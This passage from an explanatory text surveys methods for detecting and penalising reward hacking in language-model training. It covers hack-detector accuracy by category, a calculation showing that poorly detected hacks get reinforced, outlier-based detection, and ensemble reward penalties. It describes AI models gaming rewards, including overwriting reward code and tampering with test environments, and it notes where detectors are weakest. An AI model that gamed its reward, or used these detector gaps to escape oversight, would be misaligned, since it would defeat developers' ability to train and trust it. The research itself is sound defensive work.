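A detector can supply the cheating term in the combined reward. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) brought eleven public datasets of reward hacking into one format. The researchers gave six general-purpose language models 5,021 transcripts from six of the sources and asked for the probability of cheating in each. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962, but accuracy varied by category. In the table, "stronger models" are the four best that completed the whole test.

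| Kind of hacking | Stronger models | GPT-5 Nano | Most examples available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the code that computes the reward | 98–100% | 58% | 334 |
| Padding or other gaming of style | 91–95% | 66% | 2,261 |
| Concealing how a result was obtained | 90–92% | 90% | 407 |
| Passing a check without solving the task | 79–92% | 86% | 1,976 |
| Interfering with the test environment | 54–72% | 79% | 43 |

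The last row is based on few examples. On two datasets of long tool-use sessions by agents, the four stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other transcripts, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These sessions are the most similar to a deployed agent's work, but they also differ from the rest in length, format and mix of hacks, so the cause is unclear.

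Uneven detection matters more when a detector's output is used as a reward than when it is only reported, because training reinforces behaviour that gets more reward. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and success gives a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 0.5. A hack always gets the reward of 1, but incurs a penalty of 2 if detected. A hack that is detected 90 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while one that is detected 20 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Training would discourage the first hack and reinforce the second, which has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

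Quan and colleagues also trained a small detector six times, leaving out a different source each time. Average AUROC on the left-out source rose from 0.859 before training to 0.895 after. AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one source but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on another, School of Reward Hacks. The detector also became much more confident in some of its errors after training.

Changing the task format caused a larger failure. A detector trained on free-form transcripts scored 0.997 on similar transcripts but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking, slightly worse than guessing. The study held out sources rather than kinds of hacking, so even these figures may overstate how well a detector would recognise a new kind.

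### Outliers in a compressed representation

Another approach looks for replies that are unlike those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call their reward model InfoRM. It compresses each text X into a short list of numbers S and is trained to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y),

where Y records which reply people preferred and I measures shared information. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict the preference. The second removes other details of the text, and β sets how strongly.

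The researchers computed the mean of S over replies the model gave before reinforcement learning. They then measured each later reply's Mahalanobis distance D from that mean. D is the square root of the measure used earlier for lava.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from the mean than normal ones. This pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model. If the values of S follow a normal distribution, the squared distance D² has a known distribution, so developers can flag a reply when a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A rising share of flagged replies suggests that the language model is over-optimising the reward, and developers can then stop training early. They can also subtract γD from the reward during training, where γ sets the size of the penalty.

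The evidence mostly concerns familiar reward hacks, because GPT-4 looked for common patterns such as excessive caution. An unseen harm could go undetected in two ways. If the original model already gave out private addresses, replies that did so would be part of the normal cluster. If privacy never affected the training comparisons, the compression might remove the features that reveal a privacy violation, just as a terrain classifier may discard channel four.

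### Lowering the reward when reward models are unsure

A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use

P(w | data) ∝ P(w) × Π σ(α w·Δφ),

where Δφ is the difference in features between the preferred reply and the other one, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α sets how consistent the preferences are. A feature whose Δφ is zero in every pair keeps its prior, like Rob's k under inverse reward design.

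Bou and colleagues use this uncertainty to flag prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable, but they discard the uncertainty when they train a language model and use only the average weights. The resulting model's toxicity fell by about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. The true reward was a toxicity classifier, so the experiment could not reveal any other kind of harm.

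With an ensemble of reward models, training can use the same rules as cautious planning and set the reward to the lowest score, or to the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score the reply with the private address at 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 2 and the variance is 4, so subtracting the variance gives −2, which is below the 0.5 for a refusal if the models all give it about that score. If the scores for the reply are instead 2.2, 2.1, 2, 1.9 and 1.8, the variance is 0.02 and the reply keeps nearly all its reward. Models trained on the same comparisons may well give scores this close together. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

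Miao and colleagues compared several of these methods with a version of InfoRM that leaves out its distance penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's reply and how often it preferred the other method's, on prompts that test harmlessness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| InfoRM against | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 64–8 | 69–7 | 69–10 | 70–6 |
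| Ensemble, average score | 54–12 | 53–12 | 46–28 | 50–20 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 49–16 | 49–13 | 57–20 | 53–17 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 54–13 | 54–11 | 53–21 | 53–17 |
| One reward model, penalty for drifting from the original model | 35–28 | 25–27 | 38–33 | 30–38 |

All the ensembles did better against InfoRM than the single reward model did, but the two cautious rules did not consistently beat a plain average. Of the three, taking the lowest score worked best with the Llama models, and averaging worked best with the other two models. The standard penalty for drifting from the original model, which does not measure uncertainty about the reward, did better than any ensemble. It also beat InfoRM, narrowly on Llama 3 and more clearly on Qwen 2.5. Adding the distance penalty put InfoRM ahead on Qwen 2.5, by about 34 to 27.

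These prompts came from the same collection as the reward models' training data, so the comparison does not show how any of the methods would handle a new category of harm.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a text-level reward with a classifier-based one on a category of harm that neither reward covered. Mu and colleagues came closest when they trained otherwise similar language models on either human preferences or rules. However, the human preference data, the rules and the main tests all covered the same four areas.

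Researchers could test this directly by removing one category, such as self-harm, from the human comparisons, the rules and the grader's instructions, then training one model on each reward and measuring how both respond to requests about self-harm. They would also need to test the original model, which may already refuse such requests. They would have to repeat the experiment with several categories, because a single one could mislead. In the study that removed four topics from a classifier's training data, testing only violence would have suggested that missing categories do no harm, while testing only copyright would have suggested a serious problem.
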